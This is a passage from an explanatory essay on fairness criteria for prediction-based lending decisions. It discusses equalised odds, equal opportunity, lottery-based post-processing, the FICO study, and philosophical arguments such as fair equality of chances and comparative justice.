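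Hundreds of later papers proposed improvements on this method, many of them by building the constraint into training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether these methods do better. They trained more than 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them tasks from US census data such as predicting income. Earlier comparisons had often required exact equality of post-processing but only approximate equality of the newer methods, or had started from models of different quality. To separate a model's quality from its handling of fairness, Cruz and Hardt re-optimised each constrained model's cut-offs without the fairness constraint, which they call unprocessing. They then post-processed the most accurate of the resulting models. At every level of disparity, this post-processed model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others. Their study covers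 data in tables, not images or text, and they note that theorists have constructed cases in which post-processing does worse.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for models trained on privacy-preserving synthetic data. Equalised-odds post-processing was a robust option, while Pleiss and colleagues' calibrated variant gave the most variable results.

These guarantees compare rules that satisfy the same constraint, and the constraint itself can still be expensive. Smola and Smola prove that under equalised odds the error rate is at least

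$\min(p,\,1-p)\left(1 - \frac{\text{gap in approval rates}}{\text{gap in base rates}}\right)$

where p is the base rate in the whole population. The lender has p = 0.65, and its equalised-odds rule from the previous section had an approval gap of 12 points, against a base-rate gap of 30. The minimum error is therefore 21%, and that rule's actual error was 30%. If the lender also wanted approval rates within 3 points of each other, it would have to make mistakes about at least 31.5% of applicants. Lending to everybody would be wrong about 35%.

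### The FICO study

Hardt and colleagues used FICO scores to estimate what each constraint would cost a lender. American lenders widely use these scores to judge credit risk. The data were 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, for people recorded as Asian, black, Hispanic or non-Hispanic white. They counted people as defaulters if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

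At a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, 82% of people did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore modelled a lender that profits from lending to anyone with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. For this lender, a loan to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing a non-defaulter.

| Rule | Cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | one for each race | 100% |
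| Race-blind | one for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | one for each race | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | two for each race, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | one for each race | 69.8% |

Requiring equal opportunity reduced profit by 7.2% of the maximum, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. Equalised odds reduced it by 19.8%. These percentages depend heavily on the definition of default. Someone at the cut-off had an 18% chance of defaulting on some account but about a 2% chance of defaulting on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it makes the difference between their two criteria easier to see.

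The race-blind rule sacrificed almost no profit, but under it black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disparity. The cut-offs for equal opportunity lay between those of the other two rules.

Equalised odds was so much more expensive than equal opportunity because the score predicted default better for white people than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of non-defaulters in every group, but it can approve a smaller share of defaulters among white people. Equalised odds also requires it to approve the same share of defaulters in every group, so it has to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. In the model, the lender also became more cautious and approved a slightly smaller share of non-defaulters of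 every race.

### The reasons for each constraint

Hardt and colleagues' main argument is that lenders should bear the burden of uncertainty rather than applicants. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to study a small group. If it cannot tell who in that group would repay, it refuses most of them, including reliable borrowers. Under equal opportunity, it has to approve the same share of repayers in that group as in any other. Since it cannot pick them out, it has to lower the cut-off and accept more defaults. Unlike the applicants, the lender can reduce these losses by collecting better data.

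The incentive is even stronger under equalised odds, because the worst-predicted group limits what the lender can do in all the others. The lender's financial loss from predicting a group badly then no longer shrinks with the size of the group. Repayers in the groups it predicts well are also harmed, because some lose loans they would otherwise have received. The levelling-down objection concerns whether equality is worth having on such terms.

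Hardt and colleagues say much less about why equal opportunity may leave defaulters out. They call Y=1 the "advantaged" outcome and require equal chances across groups among people who repay, "without specifying any requirement for those that will ultimately default". They call this weaker than equalised odds, "though still interesting", and add that it typically reduces utility less.

Hardt, Price and Srebro come closest to defending the choice to drop the condition on defaulters in their FICO study. They acknowledge that equal opportunity makes it easier for defaulters to get loans if they belong to a minority, but reply that "the incentives are aligned properly". This cannot justify dropping the condition, because by their own account the incentive is stronger when it stays. Cost is a reason to drop it, but not a moral one, and a lender could use the same reason to drop the condition on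 repayers. Calling repayment the "advantaged" outcome suggests that repaying gives someone a claim to the loan and defaulting does not, but they never argue for this.

Hardt, Price and Srebro also caution that meeting either criterion does not prove that a classifier is fair, and failing one does not prove that it is unfair. They support this with two scenarios that seem to call for different verdicts but produce identical data on scores, groups and outcomes. They recommend post-processing only when the decision-maker can no longer invest in better features and data.

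### Objections to deciding by lottery

Many people find it hard to accept that chance should decide a loan application, and Camp calls the randomising of predictions "intuitively disturbing". *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) acknowledges the practical problem that the same person may get different decisions on different occasions. If the lender in the earlier example let people apply three times, seven in eight of those facing the coin toss would eventually get a loan, and the error rates would no longer match.

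Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined who wins and loses in such lotteries, using the same 2003 credit data with scores from 0 to 100. Under their equalised-odds rule, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with the lower score was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, a probability that no white applicant had under the rule. Small and colleagues regard this disparity as a separate kind of unfairness, and propose equalised individual odds, under which any chance of approval open to someone in one group must be open to someone in every other group.

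They fix this by replacing the flat probability between the two cut-offs with a curve that rises continuously, so that a higher score always brings a better chance. They tried four such curves. For the three groups that faced lotteries, accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points and the error rates stayed almost exactly equal. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25.

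The curves are an improvement, but some are very steep. For black applicants, a single point on the score could still change the chance of a loan by up to 9 percentage points with the gentlest curve and 42 with the steepest. Hispanic applicants had the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point, so they faced a single cut-off at a score of 30 instead of a gradual change, with no chance of a loan below it and a certain loan above it. Because no Hispanic applicant can have a 50% chance, the remedy fails Small and colleagues' own criterion in this case study.

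An ordinary cut-off also creates an abrupt jump, and a bigger one than any lottery does, because it takes an applicant from no chance to certainty in a single step. Randomness can even help to treat similar people similarly. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that if a decision-maker draws the cut-off at random from a sufficiently spread-out range, people with similar features get similar chances. The 2016 method gives everyone between the two cut-offs the same chance, even when the lender knows that some of them are much more likely to repay, and this is harder to defend.

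Sufficiency can require lotteries too. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* gives an example in which none of the best decision rules under sufficiency uses a fixed cut-off in either group.

### When equal error rates need no lottery

If two groups' ROC curves cross, the lender can put both groups at the crossing point by giving each a fixed cut-off. But the error rates at that point may suit nobody, and three or more curves will rarely meet at the same point. Hardt and colleagues describe a more favourable case, in which all groups have the same curve but reach each point on it at different scores. The best equalised-odds rule then has one fixed cut-off for each group. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) gives the general conditions under which a rule without randomness can satisfy equalised odds, and they do not always hold.

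*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) asks when no correction is necessary at all. Suppose the lender has one measurement of each applicant, and it follows a normal distribution among repayers and among defaulters in each group. The most profitable rule then satisfies equal opportunity, whatever the costs of the two errors, exactly when three conditions hold:

- The distance between the repayers' and defaulters' averages, in units of the repayers' standard deviation, is the same in both groups.
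- The ratio of the repayers' standard deviation to the defaulters' is the same in both groups.
- The base rates are the same.

Under these conditions, the predicted probabilities have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, so equalised odds also holds. The lender's base rates differ by 30 points, which rules this out.

A small tolerance is a more practical way to avoid lotteries. Cruz and Hardt extend the original method to let each group have its own pair of rates, provided neither rate differs between groups by more than a chosen amount. In one of their examples, exact equality required a lottery, but a tolerance of 5 percentage points let every group return to its own curve. For the lender, a tolerance of 10 points would be enough to allow the FPR parity rule from the previous section, whose TPRs differ by 10 points and which needs no lottery.

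Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, cite a theorem that fixed cut-offs for each group are optimal for a broad family of fairness constraints if the true probabilities are known. Exact equalised odds must be an exception when one group's curve lies entirely above another's, because no useful fixed cut-offs can then bring the groups to the same point. Jiang and Dobriban add that a lender must estimate the probabilities and cut-offs from limited data, and the estimates can be too noisy to meet the constraints. They therefore keep the lottery but try to use it as little as possible. Their method finds the best error rates that satisfy the constraints, then chooses the randomised rule that changes the fewest decisions.

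They tested it under demanding conditions, aiming to keep approval rates, TPRs, FPRs and positive predictive values within 5 points across groups. Randomising changed about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on a census income task. Accuracy fell much further on the income task, from 79% to 69%. Changing 3% of decisions cannot lower accuracy by more than 3 points, so most of that loss must have come from moving the cut-offs.

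## Fair equality of chances: benefit, group and moral claim

Hardt and colleagues assumed that people who would repay a loan have a claim to it. Later writers asked what moral conditions must hold for unequal error rates to be unfair. The fullest answer is a principle called fair equality of chances, which derives from how economists measure equality of opportunity.

### Equality of opportunity in economics

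Economists who study equality of opportunity divide the causes of a person's success into circumstances and effort. Circumstances are factors for which the person is not accountable, such as family background. Effort covers everything for which the person is accountable, which on some views includes talent as well as hard work. Opportunities are equal when people's success depends, as far as possible, only on effort.

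*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies this model to classifiers. It distinguishes a person's actual utility, which is what the decision gives them, from their effort-based utility, which is what they should get given the factors they are accountable for. If an employer uses a model to set salaries, for example, an employee's actual utility comes from the salary the model assigns, and their effort-based utility from the salary that their education and experience justify. The difference is the employee's advantage. A perfect model would give nobody an advantage, but real models make mistakes, which help some employees and harm others. Equality of opportunity requires people with the same effort-based utility to have the same prospects of gaining or losing from these mistakes, whatever their group.

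Heidari and colleagues call this condition Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. He held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of reaching desirable positions, whatever their social background.

Equalised odds follows if actual utility is the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and effort-based utility is the outcome (1 for a repayer, 0 for a defaulter). A repayer's advantage is then 0 with a loan and −1 without one, while a defaulter's is 1 with a loan and 0 without one. Repayers have the same prospects in both groups when the TPRs match, and defaulters have the same prospects when the FPRs match. The economists' idea of equality of opportunity therefore leads to equalised odds rather than the weaker criterion that Hardt and colleagues named "equal opportunity".

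Subtracting effort-based utility does not change this result, because it takes the same amount off everyone being compared. Setting effort-based utility equal to the outcome matters more, because it assumes that all repayers are equally accountable for repaying, and all defaulters for defaulting. Someone who would default because an employer withheld their wages is then held as accountable as someone who would gamble the loan away. Heidari and colleagues warn that outcomes can also reflect past injustice, and that nobody should rely on equalised odds without first examining this assumption.

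Other criteria come from other choices:

| Criterion | Effort-based utility | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | the same for everyone | the decision |
| Equalised odds | the outcome | the decision |
| Equal accuracy | the same for everyone | the squared error |
| Sufficiency | the decision | the outcome |

The entry for equal accuracy shows a flaw in that criterion, which treats a salary that is too high the same as one that is too low.

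Sufficiency needs a different model of equality of opportunity, because it measures effort by the classifier's own prediction, and the Rawlsian model requires a measure that doesn't depend on the classifier. Heidari and colleagues use the economist John Roemer's model, which compares people by their rank within their own group. Suppose Alice has five years of education and Anna three, while Ben has seven and Bob five. Alice and Ben each rank first among applicants of their own sex, so Roemer's model treats their effort as equal, although Ben has two more years. On measuring effort by a prediction, they point out that the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash.

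Their proof treats approval and refusal as the only two ranks, which is questionable. Under its original rule, the lender refuses the bottom 30% of group a and the bottom 65% of group b. The middle applicant in group a gets a loan and the one in group b does not, so people of equal rank within their groups can receive different decisions.

The mapping also gives a moral interpretation of the conflict between equalised odds and sufficiency. Choosing equalised odds means assuming that people are accountable for their outcomes, while choosing sufficiency means assuming that they are accountable for the predictions made about them. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is rarely a moral reason to want both criteria.

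### Just outcomes and fair procedures

In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) replace these models with a single principle. They start from Rawls's distinction between pure and imperfect procedures. An election is a pure procedure because it can be fair without anyone deciding beforehand who ought to win. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure because it has a correct result, which is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no court achieves it every time. Lending is also an imperfect procedure if the just result is that everyone who would repay gets a loan and no one who would default does.

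Loi and colleagues call outcomes just or unjust, and procedures fair or unfair. If "unfair" meant only "producing unjust outcomes", every imperfect procedure would be unfair. We could not then use the word to distinguish a court that favours white defendants from one that happens to favour people born on odd-numbered days.

The lender's rules from the earlier sections show how the two standards can come apart, if repayers deserve loans and defaulters do not:

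| Rule | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Total unjust outcomes | Same TPR and FPR in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 | 110 | 470 | No |
| Equalised odds, using scores | 390 | 210 | 600 | Yes |
| Coin toss for every applicant | 650 | 350 | 1,000 (on average) | Yes |

The original rule produces the fewest unjust outcomes but treats the groups unequally, while the coin toss treats them identically but gets half of all cases wrong. Loi and colleagues expect fair prediction-based rules to fall between these extremes, as the equalised-odds rule does here.

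### The principle

The principle uses three variables. The justifier, J, measures how strong a claim a person has to the good at stake. It could be merit, need, responsibility or something else, depending on a separate theory of just outcomes. The group, G, is a trait such as race or sex that doesn't justify unequal outcomes but is socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people interact across many areas of life. The benefit, U, measures how much the decision helps or harms the person. It could be measured in happiness, income or the freedom to do certain things.

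Loi and colleagues call anything else that affects the benefit, and that the justifier does not explain, luck. Date of birth is their example. If a court acquits innocent people born on odd-numbered days more often than those born on even-numbered days, some of its outcomes are unjust, because all of these people are equally innocent. The court can still be fair, since birthdays don't define social groups. It becomes unfair if luck systematically favours one social group over another. Luck is neutral when

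$E(U \mid G=g, J=j) = E(U \mid G=g', J=j)$

for all groups g and g′ and all values of j. Here E stands for the expected, or average, benefit. People with stronger claims may do better than people with weaker ones, but among people whose claims are equally strong, the average benefit must be the same in every group. An imperfect procedure satisfies fair equality of chances if and only if this condition holds.

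Loi and colleagues present the principle as necessary for fairness but not sufficient. A fair procedure may also have to meet standards that are independent of its results, such as giving people an equal say. The equation suggests another reason, since it doesn't constrain how people with stronger claims fare relative to people with weaker ones. A lender that approved 30% of repayers and 70% of defaulters in both groups would satisfy the principle while favouring the people with the weaker claim.

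### Deriving separation and sufficiency

To apply the principle, one has to decide what U and J are. Suppose the benefit is the loan itself, so U=D, and the justifier is whether the applicant would repay, so J=Y. Substituting these into the condition gives

$E(D \mid G=a, Y=y) = E(D \mid G=b, Y=y)$, for $y=1$ and for $y=0$

Since D is always 1 or 0, its average is the share of people who get a loan, so this condition is separation. The lender's original rule violates it at both values of y, because it favours group a among both repayers and defaulters.

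Separation matches the principle only if a loan is also worth the same to members of both groups. If it were worth more in group b, equal approval rates would produce unequal expected benefits.

With more than two possible decisions, equal average benefits do not guarantee separation. If a small loan is worth 1 and a large one 2, a lender could give a small loan to every repayer in group a, and a large loan to half of group b's repayers and nothing to the other half. The average benefit would be 1 in both groups, but the chances of each decision would differ. The formal proof by Loi and colleagues therefore requires the whole distribution of benefits to match, which is stricter than the equation above. For a yes-or-no decision, the two conditions are equivalent.

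Sufficiency results from swapping the roles of decision and outcome, so that U=Y and J=D:

$E(Y \mid G=a, D=d) = E(Y \mid G=b, D=d)$, for $d=1$ and for $d=0$

Loi and colleagues illustrate how a decision could justify an outcome by imagining a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and recommends racing only to those who are likely to avoid a fatal crash. The benefit is survival. Suppose that people have a full moral claim to survive if they race on the company's recommendation, but not if they race against its advice. People who received the same recommendation should then be equally likely to survive, whatever their group. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this moral theory to fit the criterion. Insurance is a more realistic example, since people who pay the same premium should arguably have the same expected payouts.

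A grading example adapted from the philosopher Robert Long shows how much depends on the choice of U and J. A teacher gives an A or a B to each of 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. In both groups, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct, so the grades satisfy sufficiency exactly.

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an A paper and got an A | 2 of 102 | 200 of 201 |
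| Wrote a B paper and got an A | 1 of 201 | 100 of 102 |

If the benefit is the grade and the justifier is the quality of the paper, these grades are grossly unfair even though their predictive values are equal. Under the principle, sufficiency would be the right test only if the benefit were having written a good paper and the grade justified it, which reverses the roles of benefit and justifier.

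Many decisions will fit neither substitution. Loi and colleagues accept that their principle may usually imply that neither separation nor sufficiency matters for fairness, and they consider this a useful result in itself.

### People with no claim

The principle applies at every value of J, including the value for people with no claim to the benefit. These people are defaulters in the lending case and, in the school-aid example that Loi and colleagues also discuss, children who would stay in school without the money and receive it only by mistake. The principle therefore leads to equalised odds. Reaching equal opportunity would require exempting people with no claim, which an extended version of the principle does by adding a further moral premise.

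Loi and colleagues say that a procedure is unfair if it tends to give undeserved advantages to some social groups more than others. A loan to someone who will default is such an advantage. A defaulter who was refused a loan can therefore complain that the lender mistakenly approves defaulters in the other group three times as often, even though refusal was the just outcome in their own case. The principle treats undeserved gains and losses alike, since both depart from the just outcome.

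### The appeal to intuition

Loi and colleagues support the principle mainly by appealing to intuitions about cases. Suppose courts convict 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men, or a welfare office helps 80% of boys in need and 70% of girls in need. They consider these inequalities unfair, at least unless something outweighs them. They would still consider them unfair after learning that race or sex was not the cause, provided the real cause is reliably associated with race or sex.

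This makes the principle demanding. Suppose a teacher is worse at judging young students' papers, and the students of one religion are younger on average than those of another. Even if the teacher ignores religion, the grading violates the principle when papers of the same quality get different average grades in the two religious groups. Loi and colleagues accept this conclusion as long as the link between age and religion is lasting in the society.

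The court and welfare cases are persuasive, but both involve people who have a claim, the innocent and the needy, so they support the principle at only one value of J. A court that acquitted 30% of guilty white men and 20% of guilty black men would test the other half of the principle. Many people would call that unfair too, though perhaps with less confidence, and the intuition seems weaker still for children who miss out on money they didn't need. Someone could accept everything Loi and colleagues say about innocent defendants and still require only one error rate to be equal.

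Their second argument is that the principle fits well with separation, sufficiency and considered judgements about particular cases. This will not persuade someone who doubts that separation has anything to do with fairness. They acknowledge that they offer no deeper argument for the view that inequality between groups matters in itself.

### Equal chances for individuals

A rival account starts from individuals. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. For cases where all claims are equally strong, *Treating Broome Fairly* reduces the theory to the rule of treating equal claims equally. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only way to satisfy those claims equally is to give it to neither. That would be fair but wasteful, and Broome thinks it would be wrong because claims also ought to be met. The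 compromise is a lottery, which gives one patient the kidney and achieves a kind of substitute fairness by giving both an equal chance.

In *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Holm (2023) applies this theory to error rates and predictive values. On his reading, the competing criteria share one idea of fairness and differ only over what gives someone a claim. His running example is an algorithm that helps doctors decide which patients to refer to a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. If having the disease creates the claim, every patient who has it should have the same chance of a referral, which Holm thinks equal false negative rates ensure. He favours error rates over predictive values because he thinks claims depend on people's actual outcomes, not on predictions about them.

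Castro and Loi (2023) reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that equal error rates do not ensure this. A TPR is the share of a group's repayers who get loans, not each repayer's chance of getting one. When the lender uses a fixed cut-off, a TPR of 0.8 in group a means that, given their scores, 640 of the 800 repayers were certain to get a loan and 160 were certain not to. Most classifiers likewise always produce the same decision from the same inputs.

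Randomising does not remove the problem. Suppose a lender approves 60% of repayers among black women and white men, and 80% among black men and white women, with equal numbers of repayers in all four groups. The approval rate for repayers is then 70% for women, men, black people and white people, but a black woman who would repay is still less likely to be approved than a black man who would.

Broome's standard would rule out almost any use of prediction. Suppose there are some repayers at every score. The lender can't tell them apart from defaulters with the same score, so it has to give both the same chance of a loan. If every repayer must have an equal chance, then all applicants must have that chance, including defaulters. The lender would have to ignore the scores, for example by holding a lottery among all applicants. A coin toss would produce more than twice as many unjust outcomes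 as the lender's original rule.

Fair equality of chances avoids this result because it compares only averages. Within a group, one repayer may be certain to get a loan and another certain to be refused. Loi and colleagues treat this as luck, which is compatible with fairness if it is neutral between groups. But it is unclear what the refused repayer gains from equal averages across groups. In *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning*, Castro and Loi respond that society owes it to real people, whose own chances may be zero or one, to give a hypothetical person who represents their social role an appropriate probability. They concede that this view is less intuitive than others. It also seems to presuppose that a person's prospects as a member of a group matter morally, the premise for which Loi and colleagues give no deeper defence.

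Castro (2024), in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, tries instead to keep Broome's focus on individuals by replacing chances with causes. A kidney lottery can be fair even if its result was inevitable, provided nobody lost because of whom they knew. The test is whether a loser would have won if only that fact had been different. In Castro's invented example, a law school admits applicants whose predicted first-year grade is above 3.7. A white man with a college average of 3.5 and an admission test score of 150 has a predicted grade of 3.8 and gets in. Had he been a black woman with the same ability and diligence, unequal treatment earlier in life would have lowered the average to 3.0 and the test score to 145. The school would then have predicted a grade of 3.5 and rejected her. If only ability and diligence give someone a claim to a place, the school is treating equal claims unequally.

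Nobody can observe how an applicant's life would have gone with a different race or sex, so this test requires a model of how these traits affect grades and test scores. Castro therefore treats error rates only as imperfect evidence that a system responds to something it should ignore. On this view, unequal rates would be a reason to investigate the lender, but equalising them would not by itself make its decisions fair.

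## When only the deserving count: the argument for dropping one error rate

Fair equality of chances covers defaulters as well as repayers, so it leads to equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues left defaulters out of equal opportunity without arguing for the omission. Anyone who defends the omission needs to explain why a lender must give repayers the same chance of a loan in every group but need not do the same for defaulters.

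### Four premises

The argument for equal opportunity has four premises:

1. The benefit is the loan, and a loan is worth the same in every group.
2. Whether applicants would repay settles whether they deserve the loan.
3. Fairness requires equal expected benefit across groups among people with equally strong claims.
4. Only repayers have claims that fairness must equalise.

With U=D and J=Y, the first three premises lead from fair equality of chances to equalised odds. Adding premise 4 removes the requirement of equal chances for defaulters, which leaves TPR parity.

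Critics also dispute premises 2 and 3, because a default may reflect past injustice and equality between groups may be the wrong aim. But equal opportunity and equalised odds both depend on these premises and differ only over premise 4, so these objections don't help in choosing between them.

### From moral judgements to criteria

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, wrote premise 4 into the principle itself. Loi and colleagues had required equal expected benefit at every value of J. Baumann and Heitz's extended principle requires it only at the morally relevant values, which they write as j*:

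$E(U \mid G=g, J=j^*) = E(U \mid G=g', J=j^*)$

for all groups g and g′ and every relevant value j*. At any other value of J, a difference between groups does not count as unfair.

Loi and colleagues had derived only separation and sufficiency. Baumann and Heitz showed that other choices of benefit, justifier and relevant values lead to most of the familiar criteria:

| Benefit (U) | Justifier (J) | Relevant values | Criterion |
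|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | none | – | Independence |
| Decision | legitimate factors | all | Conditional statistical parity |
| Decision | outcome | Y=1 and Y=0 | Equalised odds |
| Decision | outcome | Y=1 | TPR parity |
| Decision | outcome | Y=0 | FPR parity |
| Outcome | decision | D=1 and D=0 | Sufficiency |
| Outcome | decision | D=1 | Equal positive predictive values |
| Outcome | decision | D=0 | Equal false omission rates |

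Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates among applicants who share features the lender may legitimately consider, such as income. The false omission rate is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

Baumann and Heitz illustrate the step from equalised odds to TPR parity with a bank that decides that only the deserving applicants need equal chances. An imperfect rule will still approve some defaulters, but the bank would regard this as irrelevant to fairness. (Baumann and Heitz add that this would be a mistake if a loan harms people who cannot repay it and fairness requires groups to share that harm equally.)

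The extended principle includes no test for which values of J are relevant. Each value declared irrelevant makes the principle easier to satisfy, and a lender that declared them all irrelevant could satisfy it with any rule. The formula therefore states premise 4 precisely but gives no reason to believe it. Baumann and Heitz accept that their framework cannot settle such questions and that people in open societies may answer them differently.

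In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) listed the moral assumptions behind equal opportunity in lending. One is that only people who repay have a legitimate claim, so nobody needs to consider what happens to the rest. They think people can dispute these assumptions "for good reasons", and they ask whether it is acceptable to ignore the consequences for defaulters.

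### The same judgement in lending and bail

When Baumann and Heitz apply their method to bail, they arrive at FPR parity. This looks like the opposite of the criterion for lending because of how the two cases are coded.

In their bail example, Y=1 means that a defendant would reoffend, and D=1 means that the judge detains them. The benefit is release, so U=1−D. Baumann and Heitz argue that defendants deserve release only if they would not reoffend, so the people with a claim are those with Y=0. Their average benefit in group g is

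$E(1-D \mid Y=0, G=g) = 1 - \mathrm{FPR}_g$

and it is equal across groups exactly when the FPRs are equal. Swapping the labels, so that Y′=1 means not reoffending and D′=1 means release, turns this into TPR parity, the same requirement as in lending. In both cases, people who deserve the favourable decision must have the same chance of getting it in every group, and other people's chances may differ.

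The same name can also stand for opposite judgements. In the lending example, FPR parity on its own would protect only defaulters, who do not deserve the loan if premise 2 is right. The table includes this combination, but it would be strange to think that fairness matters only among people with no claim to the benefit.

Baumann and Heitz tested FPR parity on the COMPAS data. They trained a model to predict reoffending and assumed that the judge wanted to maximise accuracy, which meant detaining everyone whose predicted probability of reoffending was above 0.5. Averaged over ten divisions of the data into training and test sets, this rule detained 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 21% of the white ones. Cut-offs of 0.51 for black defendants and 0.44 for white defendants brought both rates to 30%, and accuracy fell only from 66.8% to 66.2%.

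Their reason for ignoring the other error rate only justifies giving it less weight. They call detaining people who pose no danger the "dominant" fairness issue, and treat group differences in the release of people who do reoffend as "morally irrelevant". But one inequality can matter much more than another without making the other irrelevant. If wrongful detention is merely the more serious problem, a judge should deal with it first but still has some reason to care about the other gap.

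### When the decision makes no difference

Another argument for dropping the condition on defaulters doesn't depend on what they deserve. If getting a loan makes no difference to a defaulter, then unequal chances of getting one make no difference either.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues supply the mathematics for this. They assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome, according to what it is worth to the applicant. Let w₁₀ be what approval is worth to a defaulter, and w₀₀ what refusal is worth to a defaulter. (The first digit is the decision and the second is the outcome.) In group g, a share FPR of the defaulters gets w₁₀ and the rest get w₀₀, so their average benefit is

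$E(U \mid Y=0, G=g) = w_{00} + (w_{10} - w_{00}) \times \mathrm{FPR}_g$

If these values are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

gap in defaulters' average benefit = (w₁₀ − w₀₀) × gap in FPR

When w₁₀ and w₀₀ are equal, the right-hand side is zero whatever the FPRs are. Premise 3 then holds among defaulters under any rule, so only TPR parity is still required. If the two values differ at all, defaulters have equal average benefits across groups only if the FPRs match.

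A city that gives free bus passes to people it expects to use them could be in this position. People who never take the bus gain nothing from a pass, so it does not matter to them if the city mistakenly sends more passes to non-riders in one district than in another.

The calculation for repayers is the same:

$E(U \mid Y=1, G=g) = w_{01} + (w_{11} - w_{01}) \times \mathrm{TPR}_g$

Here the TPR condition is empty if w₁₁ and w₀₁ are equal, as they would be if every repayer the lender refused could immediately get an identical loan elsewhere. If defaulters had no such alternative, equalised odds would reduce to FPR parity, and fairness would require equal chances only for the people who do not deserve the loan. Either condition can therefore drop out if the people it covers are equally well off whether or not the lender approves them.

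Premise 4 and indifference lead to the same formula, but only indifference depends on how loans affect defaulters. Suppose researchers found that many defaulters had spent their loans on urgent medical treatment and were much better off for it. A regulator who had dropped the FPR condition because loans made no difference to defaulters would have to restore it, but one who relied on premise 4 would not, because premise 4 excludes benefits to people without a relevant claim, however large. Like premise 4, Baumann and colleagues' derivation of equal opportunity leaves defaulters out of the comparison and assumes nothing about what a loan is worth to them.

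Baumann and Heitz mention indifference only in a footnote, where they expect it in "very specific situations". Lending is unlikely to be one of them, because the benefit of receiving the money would have to exactly offset the harm a defaulter later suffers for not paying it back.

The benefits and harms of a loan to a defaulter might nearly cancel out, however. Suppose refusal is worth 0 to everyone, and a loan is worth 10 to a repayer and 1 to a defaulter. A gap of 20 percentage points in TPR then lowers the average benefit to repayers in the worse-off group by 2, while the same gap in FPR lowers the average benefit to defaulters by only 0.2. A regulator who tolerated small differences in average benefit could reasonably allow a much wider gap in FPR than in TPR. The regulator would still need some limit on the FPR gap, though, and equal opportunity does not set one.

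The values may also differ between groups, contrary to premise 1. Baumann and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's point that the same resources do not always give people the same options. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to a repayer in group a and refusal is worth 0, so a TPR of 0.8 gives repayers an average benefit of 8. Suppose also that in group b the difference between getting a loan and being refused is 16 instead of 10. If this is because a loan is worth 16 and refusal 0, equal average benefits require a TPR of only 0.5 in group b. If a loan is still worth 10 but refusal is worth −6, perhaps because nobody else will lend to these people, equal average benefits require a TPR of 0.875. The regulator therefore has to know whether a loan matters more to group b because getting one is better or because being refused is worse.

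### Can someone with no claim complain?

Since defaulters are rarely indifferent to getting a loan, the case for equal opportunity in lending depends on premise 4. Its defenders can appeal to an old idea of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes its core definition from the *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, which defines justice as the constant will to give each person their due. On this view, a lender wrongs applicants if it denies them what they are due. A defaulter is not due a loan, so the lender does not wrong them by refusing it. If the lender approves other defaulters by mistake, it may harm itself or its shareholders, but it has taken nothing from the person it refused.

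This defence assumes that someone with no claim to a loan also has no claim to be treated as well as others with no claim to one. Whether that follows depends on the distinction between comparative and non-comparative justice, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg examined in 1974. Justice is non-comparative when facts about a person are enough to settle what that person is due. For example, if someone has promised John a whole pie, John is due the whole pie. Justice is comparative when what a person is due also depends on other people. If several people have a claim to the pie, John's share depends on how many they are and what principle should divide it.

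Comparative and non-comparative justice can conflict. In the encyclopedia's example, several candidates equally deserve an academic honour, but there are too few honours for all of them. Honouring only some of them is a comparative injustice. Honouring nobody avoids that, but then every candidate gets less than they deserve, which is a non-comparative injustice.

Defenders of equal opportunity can't support premise 4 by treating justice as purely non-comparative, because that would undermine premise 3. If justice were purely non-comparative, a defaulter would be due refusal however the lender treated other defaulters, which would support premise 4. But the wrong done to a refused repayer in group b would also not depend on how many repayers the lender refused in group a. The lender would have a reason to refuse fewer repayers, but no reason to refuse the same share of each group. Refusing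 10% of repayers in one group and 20% in the other would be better than refusing 30% in both. Defenders of equal opportunity must therefore think that comparisons between people matter, but only when those people have claims.

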